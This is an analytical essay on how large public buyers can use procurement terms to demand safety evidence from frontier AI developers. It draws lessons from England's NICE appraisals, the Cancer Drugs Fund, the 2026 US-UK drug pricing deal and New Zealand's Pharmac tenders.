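# Large public buyers as enforcers of safety standards on AI vendors

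## How a large public buyer can set safety terms

Governments pay for medicines, medical devices, software, weapons and now AI systems, often in larger quantities than any private customer, and they can attach conditions to the money. A health service may require trial results before it covers a drug, and a defence ministry may require proof that a supplier's network is secure. If the seller wants the contract enough, these conditions work much like regulation, even though no legislature has passed them.

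Suppose a government wants the developer of a powerful new AI model to submit it for safety testing before release, but no statute requires the developer to agree. Can the government get the model tested if its only leverage is a contract it can offer or withhold?

The US federal government has been in roughly this position since early June 2026, when the president signed an executive order on advanced AI. Under the order, developers may voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. In *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, the procurement-law scholar Tillipman (2026) argues that agencies can still make participation compulsory by writing it into their solicitations and contracts. She does not recommend governing this way. Her earlier article,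 *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), calls regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate".

Governments can sometimes influence AI vendors through powers other than contracts. In the summer of 2026, US officials used export-control authority to take one frontier model offline and then negotiated its return, as the law firm Spencer Fane recounts in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). But few governments could use such a power against a leading AI developer, whereas nearly all buy software. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) list procurement as one of four market mechanisms that could govern AI, along with insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence, though they do not think market forces alone can protect the public.

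### What the buyer would ask for

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives working definitions of the main AI terms. A general-purpose model is "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. A frontier developer trains such models or significantly extends what they can do, which excludes firms that only build products on someone else's model. An evaluation measures some property of a model or the organisation that runs it, such as how much the model would help a cyberattacker. Verification is narrower and checks whether a particular claim by the company is true. In a frontier AI audit, an independent body does both, with access to the company's private information. Monitoring continues after the audit because developers keep changing their models and the software around them, which can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. The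 test in the opening example is a pre-release evaluation, so it would cover only the first part of a model's life.

### Monopsony and mere size

Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony. May and Lee (2022), in *Purchasing Power and Buyers' Cartels*, a background paper for the OECD, trace the word to the economist Joan Robinson. In a note for the OECD's *Roundtable on Monopsony and Buyer Power* (2008), the US government also used the term for a dominant buyer. This section uses the term in that broader sense, to mean a buyer so large that its decision to purchase affects price and terms. In the textbook case, the monopsonist faces many small sellers and drives the price down by buying less than it otherwise would.

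This power depends on the buyer's share of the market in which the seller could otherwise sell. If the seller can sell the same goods elsewhere, a smaller order from one buyer changes little, even if that buyer is large. A software company with fifty billion dollars in other sales will survive losing a ministry that spends a billion dollars a year. A modest national insurer may have more power over a drug company if it is the only route by which a costly drug reaches patients in its country. In health-care guidance that they issued in 1996 and withdrew in 2023, the US antitrust agencies used 35 percent as a rough marker. They would not normally challenge hospitals for buyer power if the hospitals' joint purchases stayed below that share of a product's sales. May and Lee report that some scholars think such power is possible at fairly modest shares.

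Another reason patented drugs and frontier models fit the textbook model poorly is that the sellers are also few and powerful. May and Lee prefer the term "bargaining power" for these markets. The buyer gains by threatening to buy less, without having to carry out the threat, and the result depends on what each side could do without the other. Sellers whose costs hardly vary with output, such as drug companies, are more vulnerable because losing a sale saves them little. This applies to AI developers only in part, since the cost of training a model is fixed but the cost of running it rises with use.

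### Regulator, assessor and purchaser

Much of the experience with buyers' conditions comes from health care, where three bodies handle a new product in turn. People outside the field often confuse them.

| Role | Question | What it weighs | Effect of a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing regulator | May anyone sell this? | Safety, quality and efficacy, mostly from controlled trials | No lawful sale |
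| Health technology assessment (HTA) body | Is it worth paying for? | Benefit and cost against the treatment patients get now | Advice against public funding, binding in some systems |
| Purchaser | On what terms do we buy? | The assessor's advice, the budget and rival offers | The vendor loses this customer but may sell to others |

Regulators and HTA bodies want different evidence, as well as asking different questions. *Improving Interactions Between Health Technology Assessment Bodies and Regulatory Agencies* (Ofori-Asenso, Hallgreen and De Bruin, 2020) reports that regulators will accept a placebo comparison and a short-term laboratory result. HTA bodies prefer a comparison with standard care that measures deaths and quality of life over a lifetime. Many products win regulatory approval but are then turned down by an HTA body. Of the new medicines that the European Medicines Agency approved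 between March 2000 and March 2018, England's HTA body, NICE, recommended only 56 percent for reimbursement.

A purchaser may also be free to reject the assessor's recommendation. Canada's public drug plans can disregard the national HTA agency's advice, while Australia's government can list a medicine for subsidy only if its advisory committee has approved it, according to Perin's *The role of Health Technology Assessment in reimbursement decisions and pricing*. Within HTA, many countries separate the scientific assessment from the later value judgement. EU law now harmonises clinical assessment across the member states and leaves the value judgement to each of them, as *Technology Assessment vs. Technology Appraisal* explains. AI testing could in principle work the same way, with one expert body running the tests and many buyers deciding how to act on the results.

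For the comparison with AI, the most important fact about HTA bodies is that they usually work after a regulator has judged safety. Australia will not subsidise a medicine before its regulator has registered it, and Canada's HTA agency cannot complete a review before the regulator authorises the product. A health payer can therefore concentrate on whether a drug is good value. A US agency that buys a frontier model has no such safety judgment to rely on, since no federal licence exists. The agency can't easily make that judgment itself either. Tillipman notes that agency buyers generally lack the expertise, the test environments and the access to classified threat information to assess a leading model's cyber capabilities. Buyers who use HTA methods for frontier AI would therefore also have to do part of the regulator's job, which HTA bodies have little practice at.

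### Three instruments

Whatever the product, a public buyer has three main ways to attach conditions to its money.

A large public buyer can require **evidence before purchase**. In health care, the manufacturer typically submits a dossier of trial results with a proposed price. An AI buyer might ask for the results of dangerous-capability tests or an auditor's report. Tillipman distinguishes between a "floor" and a "discriminator" in US procurement. A vendor without the evidence required by a floor cannot win, while evidence used as a discriminator only improves the vendor's score against its rivals, though it can change behaviour well before anyone announces a requirement. Clear criteria may also influence product development. *What is the Value of Developing an HTA Process?* (Murphy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) suggests that published evidence rules could steer manufacturers' research,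 depending on the size of the market they cover.

**Conditions on price** make the amount or continuation of payment depend on how well the product turns out to work. Payers rely on them when evidence is limited. The Office of Health Economics, OHE (2022), a London research organisation, explains that fast-track licensing brings drugs to market with less evidence, so payers know neither how much better a drug is than existing treatment nor what price would be fair. One response is conditional coverage, under which the payer funds the drug while more evidence is collected and then decides again. Canada's HTA agency can recommend reimbursement for a limited time on this basis, and other agreements link payment to results in patients. But May and Lee warn that unpredictable demands, such as retrospective discounts, make it harder for suppliers to forecast a return and may discourage them from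 innovating.

**Post-market obligations** require the seller, after the sale, to keep a registry of patients, report incidents, and notify the buyer of changes. They probably matter more for AI than for drugs because models, unlike pills, often change after approval. Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Where the government's contractor has built its product on another company's model, these duties reach the model's developer only through a flow-down, a term that the contractor must impose on its own suppliers.

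### The bargain in two inequalities

Whether any of these instruments works depends on two comparisons. The vendor makes the first, and accepts the buyer's terms if

*profit from the sale + value of the buyer's approval elsewhere > cost of complying.*

The buyer makes the second. Its threat to refuse is credible if

*value of going without > value of buying without the terms.*

"Going without" includes buying from somebody else.

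Suppose a small country's tax authority wants a language model to draft replies to taxpayers, and wants the developer to pay for independent testing first. The contract would bring the developer $20 million in profit before the cost of testing, paperwork and delay, which would be $30 million. The developer would reject the contract on those terms alone. But several banks would treat the authority's approval as a reason to buy the model, which would bring in another $15 million. The developer therefore signs, because the total of $35 million exceeds the cost.

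The threat to refuse an untested model works only if the developer believes it. Suppose the untested model is worth $15 million to the authority, after the price and an allowance for mistakes, while a rival's weaker but tested model is worth $20 million. The authority would rather buy the rival's model, so its refusal is credible. Without a rival, refusing would mean answering letters by hand, for a gain of zero. The authority would then buy the untested model if pressed, and the developer knows this. The developer would get the $20 million the sale is worth to it whether or not it complied. Compliance would add only $15 million in approval and cost $30 million, so it would decline. The buyer is also in its strongest position before it signs. If switching to the rival two years into the contract would cost $10 million, the rival's model would be worth only $10 million to the authority, less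 than the untested one, and the threat would no longer be credible.

China's national drug negotiations are a large-scale example of the vendor's side of this. Since 2016 the government has offered to put innovative drugs on the national insurance list if the manufacturers cut their prices. *A Double Dose of Reform* (Barwick, Swanson and Xia, 2026) found that retail prices fell by 48 percent and use rose by 350 percent. The paper's model of the cancer-drug market indicates that negotiation without the insurance coverage would have achieved nothing, because firms could already sell privately at their own prices and had no reason to lower them. The profit in the first inequality is therefore the *extra* profit, over what the vendor would earn if the buyer said no. Even when facing an insurer for more than a billion people, the cancer-drug firms had an estimated bargaining weight of 0.66, where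 1 would give them all the power.

A quarter of the negotiations failed, so refusal does happen, and talks over better drugs succeeded more often. That pattern is encouraging for patients, but it suggests that a buyer of AI would find it hardest to refuse the most capable products, which it also has the most reason to test.

How much a refusal hurts the vendor depends on what the buyer can withhold. In *External referencing and pharmaceutical price negotiation*, Garcia Mariñoso, Jelovac and Olivella distinguish "weak threats", where the payer can only decline to reimburse a drug, from "tough threats", where it can keep the drug off the market. European payers mostly have the weak kind, because a different agency authorises drugs. Yet a weak threat can come close to a ban if patients have a subsidised alternative, since hardly anyone will then pay full price for the unreimbursed drug. Substitutes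 therefore make refusal easier for the buyer and more damaging to the vendor. The US government, as Tillipman points out, also writes the rules and controls entry to the public market. A government with those powers can threaten more than the loss of one sale.

Meeting one buyer's terms can help or hurt a vendor's sales to others. When one country caps its drug prices by reference to another's, a price concession in the second country costs the manufacturer money in both, and in Garcia Mariñoso and colleagues' weak-threat model the second country ends up paying more. Safety work often helps the vendor's other sales, because the vendor can do it once and show it to every customer. US agencies must buy information technology that people with disabilities can use, and Tillipman describes how vendors' proof of conformity became a credential with other customers. Many vendors found it cheaper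 to build accessibility into every copy than to keep a separate federal version. A buyer with a small share of a vendor's sales may depend entirely on this spillover for its leverage.

### Four questions for any case

The buyer's share of demand determines how much profit a vendor has at stake, which for some AI developers may be nothing. Brundage and colleagues favour audit requirements in public procurement but concede that not every frontier developer sells to government.

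A public buyer can refuse a product more easily if a rival product exists or if the buyer can manage tolerably without either. Refusing is harder if the buyer has a legal duty to provide the product or has depended on it for years.

A buyer needs a way to check compliance, because a vendor that expects no check can sign the terms and avoid the cost of meeting them. The cheapest evidence is self-attestation, the vendor's own statement that it meets the requirement. A third-party audit is stronger, but audits vary in how much assurance they give. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for frontier AI. Only the highest would let auditors rule out material deception by the company, and the top two are not yet feasible.

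*What does the buyer do when terms are broken?* Cancelling the contract is the obvious penalty, but the second inequality applies again, and by now the product is installed and staff rely on it. A buyer that can't accept the consequences of cancelling may still be able to withhold a payment or cut the price, and a vendor will find that threat easier to believe.

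## England: NICE and the National Health Service

England's National Health Service (NHS) uses general taxation to buy medicines for the whole country. Since 1999 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), England's HTA body, has judged which new medicines are worth their price. The NHS must by law pay for the medicines NICE recommends, so companies have a strong reason to meet its requests. They submit trial data and an economic model, and very often lower the price.

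### One drug's appraisal

The brain-tumour drug vorasidenib shows each stage of the process, because NICE refused it and then approved it six months later. Servier, a French company, sells it as a daily pill for people with certain slow-growing tumours who have had surgery and do not yet need chemotherapy or radiotherapy. Doctors otherwise offer these patients only regular scans. At the list price of £15,000 for thirty tablets, a year of vorasidenib costs about £180,000.

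An appraisal begins with a submission from the company. For vorasidenib, Servier relied on a single trial, INDIGO, in which 168 people took the drug and 163 took a placebo. By March 2023 the cancer had progressed in 32 percent of those taking vorasidenib and 64 percent of those taking the placebo, according to NICE's draft guidance, *Vorasidenib for treating astrocytoma or oligodendroglioma with IDH1 or IDH2 mutations* (2025). The trial did not show whether the drug helped people live longer. Only one participant had died, and 70 of the 78 placebo patients who went on to further treatment had switched to vorasidenib, which made any later comparison harder to interpret. Servier therefore had to use a model to project survival many years ahead.

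An external assessment group, independent of the company, then writes a critique. One dispute over vorasidenib concerned the discount rate, the percentage by which a model reduces costs and benefits for each year in the future. At NICE's standard rate of 3.5 percent, a year of good health twenty years away counts as about half a year now. Servier used 1.5 percent, at which it counts as about three quarters. NICE allows the lower rate only for lasting treatments that restore people to full or nearly full health when they would otherwise die or live with severe impairment. Vorasidenib delays the disease without curing it, and the committee sided with the assessment group.

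The committee, which also hears from doctors and patients, turned the drug down in a draft decision in October 2025. It was too unsure about survival and quality of life to give a most likely figure for cost-effectiveness. NICE invited comments until 4 November and scheduled a second committee meeting. Servier then revised its model, using the 3.5 percent rate and making other changes. NICE paused the appraisal in January 2026, as the charity brainstrust recounts in *Vorasidenib approved for NHS use in England*. At the time, NICE was holding back drugs that exceeded its spending limit but might fall within the higher one ministers had promised. It recommended vorasidenib on 29 April.

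### The cost of a QALY

NICE needs a common unit of benefit to compare a brain-tumour drug with a heart drug, for example. It uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which multiplies years of life by a weight for quality of life. The weight is 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as death, and it comes from surveys that ask the public to judge different states of health. Four years at a weight of 0.7 make 2.8 QALYs.

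NICE then divides the added cost of a treatment by the QALYs it adds. Health economists call the result the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio:

*ratio = (cost of new treatment − cost of current care) ÷ (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with current care)*

Suppose patients now live two years at a weight of 0.8, which is 1.6 QALYs, and a new drug would give them the 2.8 QALYs above, a gain of 1.2. The drug costs £60,000 per patient but saves £12,000 of other care, so the added cost is £48,000, or £40,000 per QALY gained. If NICE will accept only £25,000 per QALY, the added cost can be no more than 1.2 × £25,000 = £30,000. The company can't improve its trial results at this stage, so it has to cut the price by £18,000, or 30 percent.

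NICE also gives extra weight to QALYs gained by people with severe conditions, and small changes in that weight make a large difference to the price cut a company must offer. With a severity weight of 1.2, the gain in the example counts as 1.44 QALYs and the company need only cut its price by £12,000. With a weight of 1.7, it would not need to cut its price at all. Servier originally claimed a weight of 1.7 for vorasidenib, which depended on its low discount rate. When it accepted the standard rate, the weight fell to 1.2.

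The maximum acceptable ratio is a range, which was £20,000 to £30,000 until spring 2026 and is now £25,000 to £35,000. Committees choose a lower point in the range when the evidence is uncertain and a higher one when a drug has benefits that the model does not capture. For vorasidenib, the committee first wanted a ratio near the bottom of the old range. In NICE's final guidance of the same title (2026), it accepted one around the middle of the new range because it had come to believe that the model understated the value of reducing seizures, delaying radiotherapy for young patients and relieving carers.

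The acceptable figure had therefore risen from roughly £20,000 to roughly £30,000. About half of that rise came from ministers lifting the range, since the middle of the old range was £25,000. The other half came from the committee changing its mind on much the same trial evidence. NICE keeps the drug's actual ratio secret, so outsiders can't tell whether vorasidenib would have passed under the old range.

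Regulations from 2013 require the NHS to comply with a NICE recommendation within 90 days. In a parliamentary answer, *Cancer: Drugs*, the health minister Ahmed (2026) explained that cancer drugs get interim money even sooner, from the first positive draft, which can bring access forward by up to five months. The duty to comply makes a recommendation very valuable to the company. It also means that the NHS has nearly all of its power to refuse a drug before NICE decides. NICE can attach conditions when it recommends a drug. Its recommendation of vorasidenib, for example, holds only if Servier supplies the drug at the agreed discount, and doctors must stop the drug if the cancer progresses.

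### Discounts and rebates

The size of Servier's discount is confidential, as are the cost-effectiveness figures that depend on it. Because some countries peg their prices to those paid elsewhere, a secret discount costs a company less than an open one, which probably helps the NHS get a larger discount. But nobody outside the process can check whether the NHS got a good deal. Another country's health service can read NICE's criticisms of a company's evidence and use them in its own negotiations, but it can't see the resulting price.

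Under a separate scheme, the Voluntary Scheme for Branded Medicines Pricing, Access and Growth (VPAG), companies repay a percentage of what the NHS spends on their branded medicines. In *Changes to UK's VPAG*, Barham puts the rate for newer medicines at 22.9 percent in 2025 and 14.5 percent in 2026. Older medicines carry rates between 10 and 35 percent. NICE assesses the value of individual products, while the rebate helps contain the total bill regardless of how well a particular drug works.

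A drug that is good value can still be hard to afford if many people need it. NHS England, which runs the service, therefore applies a budget impact test with a threshold of £40 million and negotiates further rebates. *Testing a new approach to the Budget Impact Test* (Turner, 2026) describes a pilot that lets a company offset such a rebate by paying for improvements in NHS services.

### Companies that decline to submit

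NICE evaluates around 70 medicines a year and recommends 91 percent of them, by its own count (2025). If a company declines NICE's invitation to submit evidence, NICE terminates the appraisal and the NHS has no duty to pay for the drug. Doctors can still request funding for individual patients, though this is much harder than prescribing a recommended drug.

Barham reports that terminations have made up about 20 percent of NICE's recommendations since 2019/20. If NICE approves 91 percent of the rest, it approves about 73 percent of all appraisals. Figures in *Access to medicines in England* (2026), from the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the industry's trade body, are similar. Of 220 uses of medicines that European regulators approved between 2022 and 2025 and that reached NICE, 61 ended in termination or refusal, which leaves 72 percent.

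Many recommendations also cover only some of the patients for whom the drug is licensed. *NICE Optimised Decisions* (2026) estimates that about 60 percent of eligible patients gain access, although nine in ten decisions are positive. The estimate is rough because the researchers had enough data for only 42 of the 101 restricted decisions.

In November 2024, NICE and the ABPI asked some companies why they stay away from NICE appraisals. For 70 percent of the products discussed, the company had expected NICE to find the drug not clinically and cost-effective. Barham obtained details of the exercise through a freedom of information request and found the evidence more limited than it appeared, because the interviewers spoke to nine drug companies, which accounted for only 46 of the 93 terminations in the period. A broader analysis, *What Is Driving the Increase in Terminated NICE Appraisals?*,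 found that cost-effectiveness explained a lower share of terminations overall, but that this share rose from zero between 2008 and 2011 to 46 percent since 2023. Another 14 percent of terminations over the whole period came from companies that had decided not to launch in the UK.

Some of these absences occur because a company would have to cut its price too far to meet the limit, and not applying saves everyone time. The absences are more worrying for a buyer that wants safety evidence, because a company that expects a bad result can avoid showing its evidence by giving up the sale. The buyer then learns nothing about a product that other customers may still be using. An AI developer with an awkward test result could do the same if the tests were only a condition of one government's contract.

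### Paying while the evidence comes in

When a drug looks promising but the evidence is too weak for a full recommendation, NICE can recommend managed access, England's form of conditional coverage. Most experience with managed access comes from the Cancer Drugs Fund. The government set up the fund in 2011 to pay for expensive cancer drugs with uncertain benefits, and reformed it in 2016 to require that NICE reassess every drug in it using more data.

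A drug must meet two main tests to enter the fund. It must have the potential to be cost-effective, and further data must be likely to settle the committee's doubts. Vorasidenib failed the second test in 2025 because the committee thought a few more years of data would not answer its main questions. If a drug enters, the company, NICE and NHS England sign a data collection agreement that sets out what they will measure and where the data will come from. The data usually come from longer follow-up of the company's trial and from NHS records of patients who take the drug, mostly in a national database called Systemic Anti-Cancer Therapy (SACT). The agreement typically lasts three to five years. NICE then appraises the drug again from the start, and the drug leaves the fund with a recommendation for routine use, a narrower recommendation or a refusal.

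The agreements often fail to cover the committee's questions. Trigg, Barnish and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Uncertainties and Data Collection Agreements*, compared the committees' key uncertainties with the planned data collection in all 39 cases that entered the fund between July 2016 and December 2020. The committees had named 108 key uncertainties, 48 of them about how long patients would live. Only 17 of the 39 agreements addressed every uncertainty, yet 30 of the 39 planned to collect data on matters the committee had not raised. Some gaps were hard to avoid, since a few years of data can show only so much about lifetime survival. Others look like poor drafting. For example, seven of the uncertainties concerned how long patients would stay on a drug, and agreements commonly left this out even though NHS records can show it quite easily.

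Writing a question into an agreement doesn't guarantee an answer either. NICE's own staff are checking what became of the questions, and Okediji, Austin and colleagues presented preliminary results in November 2026 in *Does Participation in the UK Cancer Drugs Fund Resolve Uncertainty*. In a random sample of 12 drugs, they found 30 uncertainties in the agreements. By the time of reappraisal, the new data had resolved 37 percent of them and partly resolved another 17 percent, while 47 percent remained open. The sample is small, but it includes only doubts that somebody had planned to address, so the share resolved among all of the committees' doubts is probably lower.

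Despite this, NICE recommends nearly every drug that leaves the fund. In *Don't Think Twice, It's All Right*, Kang and Cairns (2022) found that it recommended 21 of the first 24. In *Bridging the Uncertainty*, Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa count 23 positive decisions out of 24 between February 2022 and March 2025. The typical drug had spent 43.6 months in the fund, and drugs often stayed longer than planned.

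One possible explanation is that NICE chooses drugs that turn out to work. Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa found that the health gains companies claimed at exit were close to those they had claimed at entry, and suggested that the early predictions were mostly accurate. But the companies supplied both sets of figures. Results in NHS records are less favourable, and committees have made little use of them. Kang and Cairns found that longer follow-up of the trials helped settle questions about survival, but data from ordinary NHS patients had done little to reduce uncertainty.

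*Improving the use of real-world evidence from managed access* (Claire, Adam and colleagues, 2025), a report from a NICE research unit, comes closest to testing whether the neglected data would have mattered. The researchers put the SACT records into the economic models for 11 past reappraisals. NHS patients typically died sooner than trial patients. They often stopped treatment sooner too, which saved money and sometimes offset the effect of the earlier deaths on the cost per QALY. In five cases the cost per QALY rose by at least 20 percent, and in one of those it nearly tripled. The researchers judge that the new figures would probably have influenced the committee in five of the 11 cases. They mostly picked cases where NHS and trial results seemed to differ, so the share among all drugs is likely to be lower. They also had no NHS data on patients who received the older treatments, so they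 had to assume that each drug's relative advantage was the same as in the trial.

The promised data seem to have changed few of the yes-or-no decisions, but they sometimes changed the terms. Five of the 24 drugs in Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa's count ended up with a narrower group of eligible patients. Trigg and colleagues note that a company can also make up for remaining doubts by offering a bigger discount at exit. If that happens often, the reappraisal may matter more than the approval rate suggests, but we can't know because prices are confidential. Refusing a drug is harder at exit than at entry, because by then doctors have been prescribing it for three or four years and patients expect to get it.

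Managed access might also encourage companies to apply with less evidence. *An Assessment of the Maturity of Cancer Survival Data* (Kang, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) examined 301 cancer appraisals from 2011 to 2023. It calls survival data "highly immature" if fewer than 20 percent of the trial's patients had died. The share of appraisals with such data rose from 16 to 43 percent after the reformed fund opened. After adjustment for changes in the kinds of cancers and trials, the rise was from 25 to 40 percent and could be due to chance. Drug regulators were also approving medicines earlier during these years, so the fund may not have been the cause. Still, a buyer that offers to pay before the evidence is complete should expect some sellers to accept.

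### The trade deal of 2026

No government changed NICE's standard range for 26 years, even though inflation steadily reduced its real value. The Pharmaceutical Journal reported in *Is the government's pricing dispute with industry affecting medicines access for patients?* that the ABPI wanted the range doubled. On 1 December 2025 the UK government announced an increase to between £25,000 and £35,000 as part of a deal with the United States, which agreed not to put tariffs on British pharmaceutical exports for three years.

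The two governments published the full text in April 2026. *U.S. UK Pharma Pricing Arrangement* (2026), released by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), commits the UK to raising the net price that the NHS pays for new medicines, after all discounts and rebates, by 25 percent, and lists the higher NICE range as one of the means. If the commitment did not cover the net price, the NHS could have accepted a higher limit at NICE and recovered the money in other ways. American negotiators had anticipated this. Under the outline they announced in December, in *U.S. Government Announces Agreement in Principle with the United Kingdom*, Britain would also keep the VPAG rebate on newer medicines at or below 15 percent until the scheme ends in 2028.

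To carry out its side, the UK government had to change the regulations to give ministers a new power to direct NICE to use a particular threshold range. NICE's board paper *Changes to cost effectiveness threshold* (2025) presents this as a clarification, with ministers responsible for the medicines budget and NICE for the methods, and adds that the power does not extend to other methods or decisions. The demands for evidence have not changed. A company must submit the same dossier to the same reviewers as before, but it can now get a higher price.

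NICE is about as well placed as a public buyer can be, with clear published rules, decades of experience and a whole country's health service behind it. The US government still weakened NICE's terms by threatening tariffs on British exports, which made holding out less valuable to Britain. American officials wanted other rich countries to pay more for new drugs so that Americans could pay less. Drug companies had also threatened to move investment out of the UK. Firms from third countries, such as Servier, benefited too. Governments outside the United States that set conditions for American AI developers could face the same kind of pressure, and most would have less to bargain with than Britain had.

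People disagree about how much the change will help patients. NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines or new uses of medicines a year. The cost could be larger than that suggests, because companies can also charge more for drugs that NICE would have approved anyway. In the worked example, the highest added cost that NICE could accept for the same 1.2 QALYs rises by £6,000 per patient.

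Several health economists think patients as a whole will lose. Researchers at the University of York estimate that the NHS's existing services produce a QALY for £5,000 to £15,000, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds*. If so, a drug that costs £30,000 per QALY displaces at least two QALYs of other care for each one it provides. By this reasoning, the old range was already too high. Two of the York economists, Karl Claxton and Mark Sculpher, estimate that each extra £1 billion a year spent on drugs leads to more than 4,500 deaths and the loss of almost 120,000 years of healthy life each year, as Barham reports.

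There is no agreed figure for the cost. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, suggested about £1 billion. The government's budget forecasters expected spending on branded medicines to rise by £3.3 billion between 2025/26 and 2028/29, while Claxton puts the eventual cost of the higher range alone at around £5 billion. In April 2026 a BMJ Group comment article, *The UK government must publish a detailed impact assessment*, called on ministers to set out the costs and benefits.

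Streeting answered that the government would not cut services to pay for the deal, since the money would come from an increase already in the health budget. The economist Ed Wilson of the University of Exeter pointed out that the same increase could have gone to shortening waiting lists, where he thinks it would have bought more health. His arithmetic seems right to me, provided the York estimates are roughly correct. NICE accepts the principle, and in its guidance on the change it tells committees to keep considering the care that each recommendation displaces. The industry stresses the patients who gain. In November 2026 the ABPI estimated that 15,000 a year could benefit, as Marshall (2026) reported in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*. That estimate does not cover the patients whose care would be displaced, who are the subject of the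 economists' objection.

Early results favour the change, with caveats. Andrews and Macaulay, in *Have NICE's Increased Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds Improved Technology Appraisal Outcomes?*, compared appraisals before and after the new range took effect on 24 March 2026. Counting terminated appraisals, NICE recommended 42.3 percent in the first three months, up from 33.0 percent in 2025. Terminations after companies failed to submit fell from 24.2 to 19.2 percent. But the recommendation rate had dropped to 23.3 percent between the announcement and the start date, apparently partly because companies were waiting for the better terms and NICE had paused borderline cases. So some of the later improvement is probably a backlog clearing.

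NICE still refuses drugs. In September 2026 it issued draft guidance against lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that the American company Gilead sells to prevent HIV. Bone (2026), in *NICE rejects long-acting HIV prevention treatment lenacapavir for NHS use*, reports that NICE accepted that the injection reduces the risk of infection more than existing pills do, but judged it poor value for the NHS.

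## New Zealand: one buyer with a fixed medicines budget

New Zealand's government sets a fixed medicines budget, and an agency called Pharmac decides which medicines to fund within it. By contrast, when NICE recommends a drug, the NHS has to find the money for it. New Zealand's budget for 2026/27 is NZ$1.806 billion, according to Pharmac's *Budget bid information*. Pharmac negotiates prices but rarely buys or stocks medicines itself. A separate regulator, Medsafe, judges whether medicines are safe enough to sell. Pharmac describes itself as the only agency in the world that both chooses medicines and manages a fixed budget for them.

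*Pharmaceutical policies in Australia and New Zealand* (Babar, 2015) calls Pharmac "a very effective monopsony purchaser". Private insurers pay about 2 percent of the country's medicine costs, compared with 30 percent in Canada and the United States, according to older figures in *New Zealand consumers' perceptions of private insurance for pharmaceuticals*. Few patients can afford to buy an expensive drug that Pharmac turns down. But New Zealand has only about five million people, so a global drug company loses very little by not selling there.

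### Ranking every drug against the others

A drug company usually applies for funding, though doctors and patients can too. A committee of clinicians reviews the evidence. It may advise Pharmac to decline the drug, to fund it with low, medium or high priority, or to fund it only if it costs no more than existing treatment. Pharmac then estimates the costs and benefits, and four times a year its staff and advisers rank the candidates against each other, as Pharmac's *Prioritisation* explains. The drugs it would like to fund go on a waiting list, which held 162 applications on 30 June 2026, according to Pharmac's *Prioritisation activity in the June quarter* (2026).

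Pharmac has no equivalent of NICE's limit on the cost per QALY, and no deadline for deciding. It funds a drug once it has agreed a price with the company and has enough money for this year and later years.

Suppose Pharmac has $10 million a year to spare. Drug A would use all of it and give patients 400 QALYs, while drugs B and C would together cost the same and give 350. If A's maker asks for $12 million, Pharmac does not have the money, and it can buy B and C instead for only 50 fewer QALYs. The maker therefore has good reason to believe Pharmac will refuse. It would have less reason if it knew that A ranked first and that nothing else came close, so Pharmac keeps its ranking secret.

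### Subsidies, bundles and rebates

Pharmac's *Medicines and medical devices contract negotiation* describes its other methods. One is reference pricing, in which Pharmac can pay the same subsidy for all drugs that have the same or a similar effect, such as oral contraceptives. A company may charge more than the subsidy, but its patients then pay the difference, so it risks losing them. Pharmac tries to keep at least one drug in each group free of any surcharge.

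Pharmac has less bargaining power over a patented drug with no close substitute. It can agree to a bundle, in which the company cuts the price of its older drugs if Pharmac funds the new one. Pharmac acknowledges that bundles have sometimes led it to fund products its advisers had given a lower priority. A company may also pay a rebate, which keeps its real price secret, as in England, or agree to refund some or all of the spending above an annual cap.

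### A paracetamol tender

Once a patent expires and several companies can make a drug, Pharmac can hold a tender. It has run tenders every year since 1997. Tendered products now make up nearly half of subsidised medicines by volume, but only about 20 percent of the budget. Under the rules in Pharmac's *For suppliers*, the winner gets up to 95 percent of the funded market for about three years. Before the 2020/21 round, Pharmac offered sole supply, with no allowance for other brands.

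In November 2025 Pharmac invited bids to supply 500 mg paracetamol tablets in large blister packs. Pharmac's *Invitation to Tender* (2025) put the market outside hospitals at 403 million tablets a year, worth $7.97 million at the existing subsidy. A company called Miro already had the only listed brand. It won again, but it had to cut the price of 1,000 tablets from $19.75 to $12.06, according to Pharmac's *March 2026 Tender notification* (2026). The saving is 39 percent:

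*403,495 packs × ($19.75 − $12.06) = about $3.1 million a year*

If New Zealanders keep taking tablets at the same rate, that comes to about $9.3 million by the contract's end in June 2029. Miro had no listed rival, but foreign companies could also bid, and without the contract it would have lost nearly the whole market. Pharmac expects the year's tender to free up $30 million to $50 million for new treatments.

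Tenders do not always lower prices. In July 2025 Pharmac awarded contracts for 76 products for use outside hospitals that had only one listed brand and kept it. Of the prices in Pharmac's *Tender results* (2025), 68 rose, five fell and three stayed the same. A pack of amoxicillin capsules went from $27.50 to $54. These figures exclude medicines that switched to a new brand. Scoop's *19 Funded Medicines To Change Brands Following Community Consultation* puts their number at 19, and Pharmac probably got better prices on many of them. Manufacturers' costs had probably risen as well. Still, a buyer gains much less from offering a whole country's demand when only one company wants it.

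Pharmac can also use a tender to get a safer product. It stated a preference for blister packs of colchicine, a gout drug, after advice that they may reduce the risk of overdose. Pharmac's *Correction 2 to January 2026 Tender Notification* (2026) confirms that the winning brand comes in blister packs. Pharmac also required certification under the EU's medical device regulation for non-hormonal contraceptive coils. In Tillipman's terms, the packaging preference was a discriminator and the certification requirement was a floor. Pharmac did not have to do its own testing in either case.

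### How low the prices are

In *Australia's bad drug deal*, a report for the Grattan Institute think tank, Duckett (2013) found that New Zealand paid a sixth as much as Australia's public scheme for the same drugs, and estimated that Australia was overpaying by at least A$1.3 billion a year. The Australian Financial Review (2013) gave the example of a cholesterol drug that cost Australians and their government A$67.54 for 30 tablets, while New Zealand's wholesale price was $5.80 for 90. A later Grattan Institute report still found Australian prices more than three times as high.

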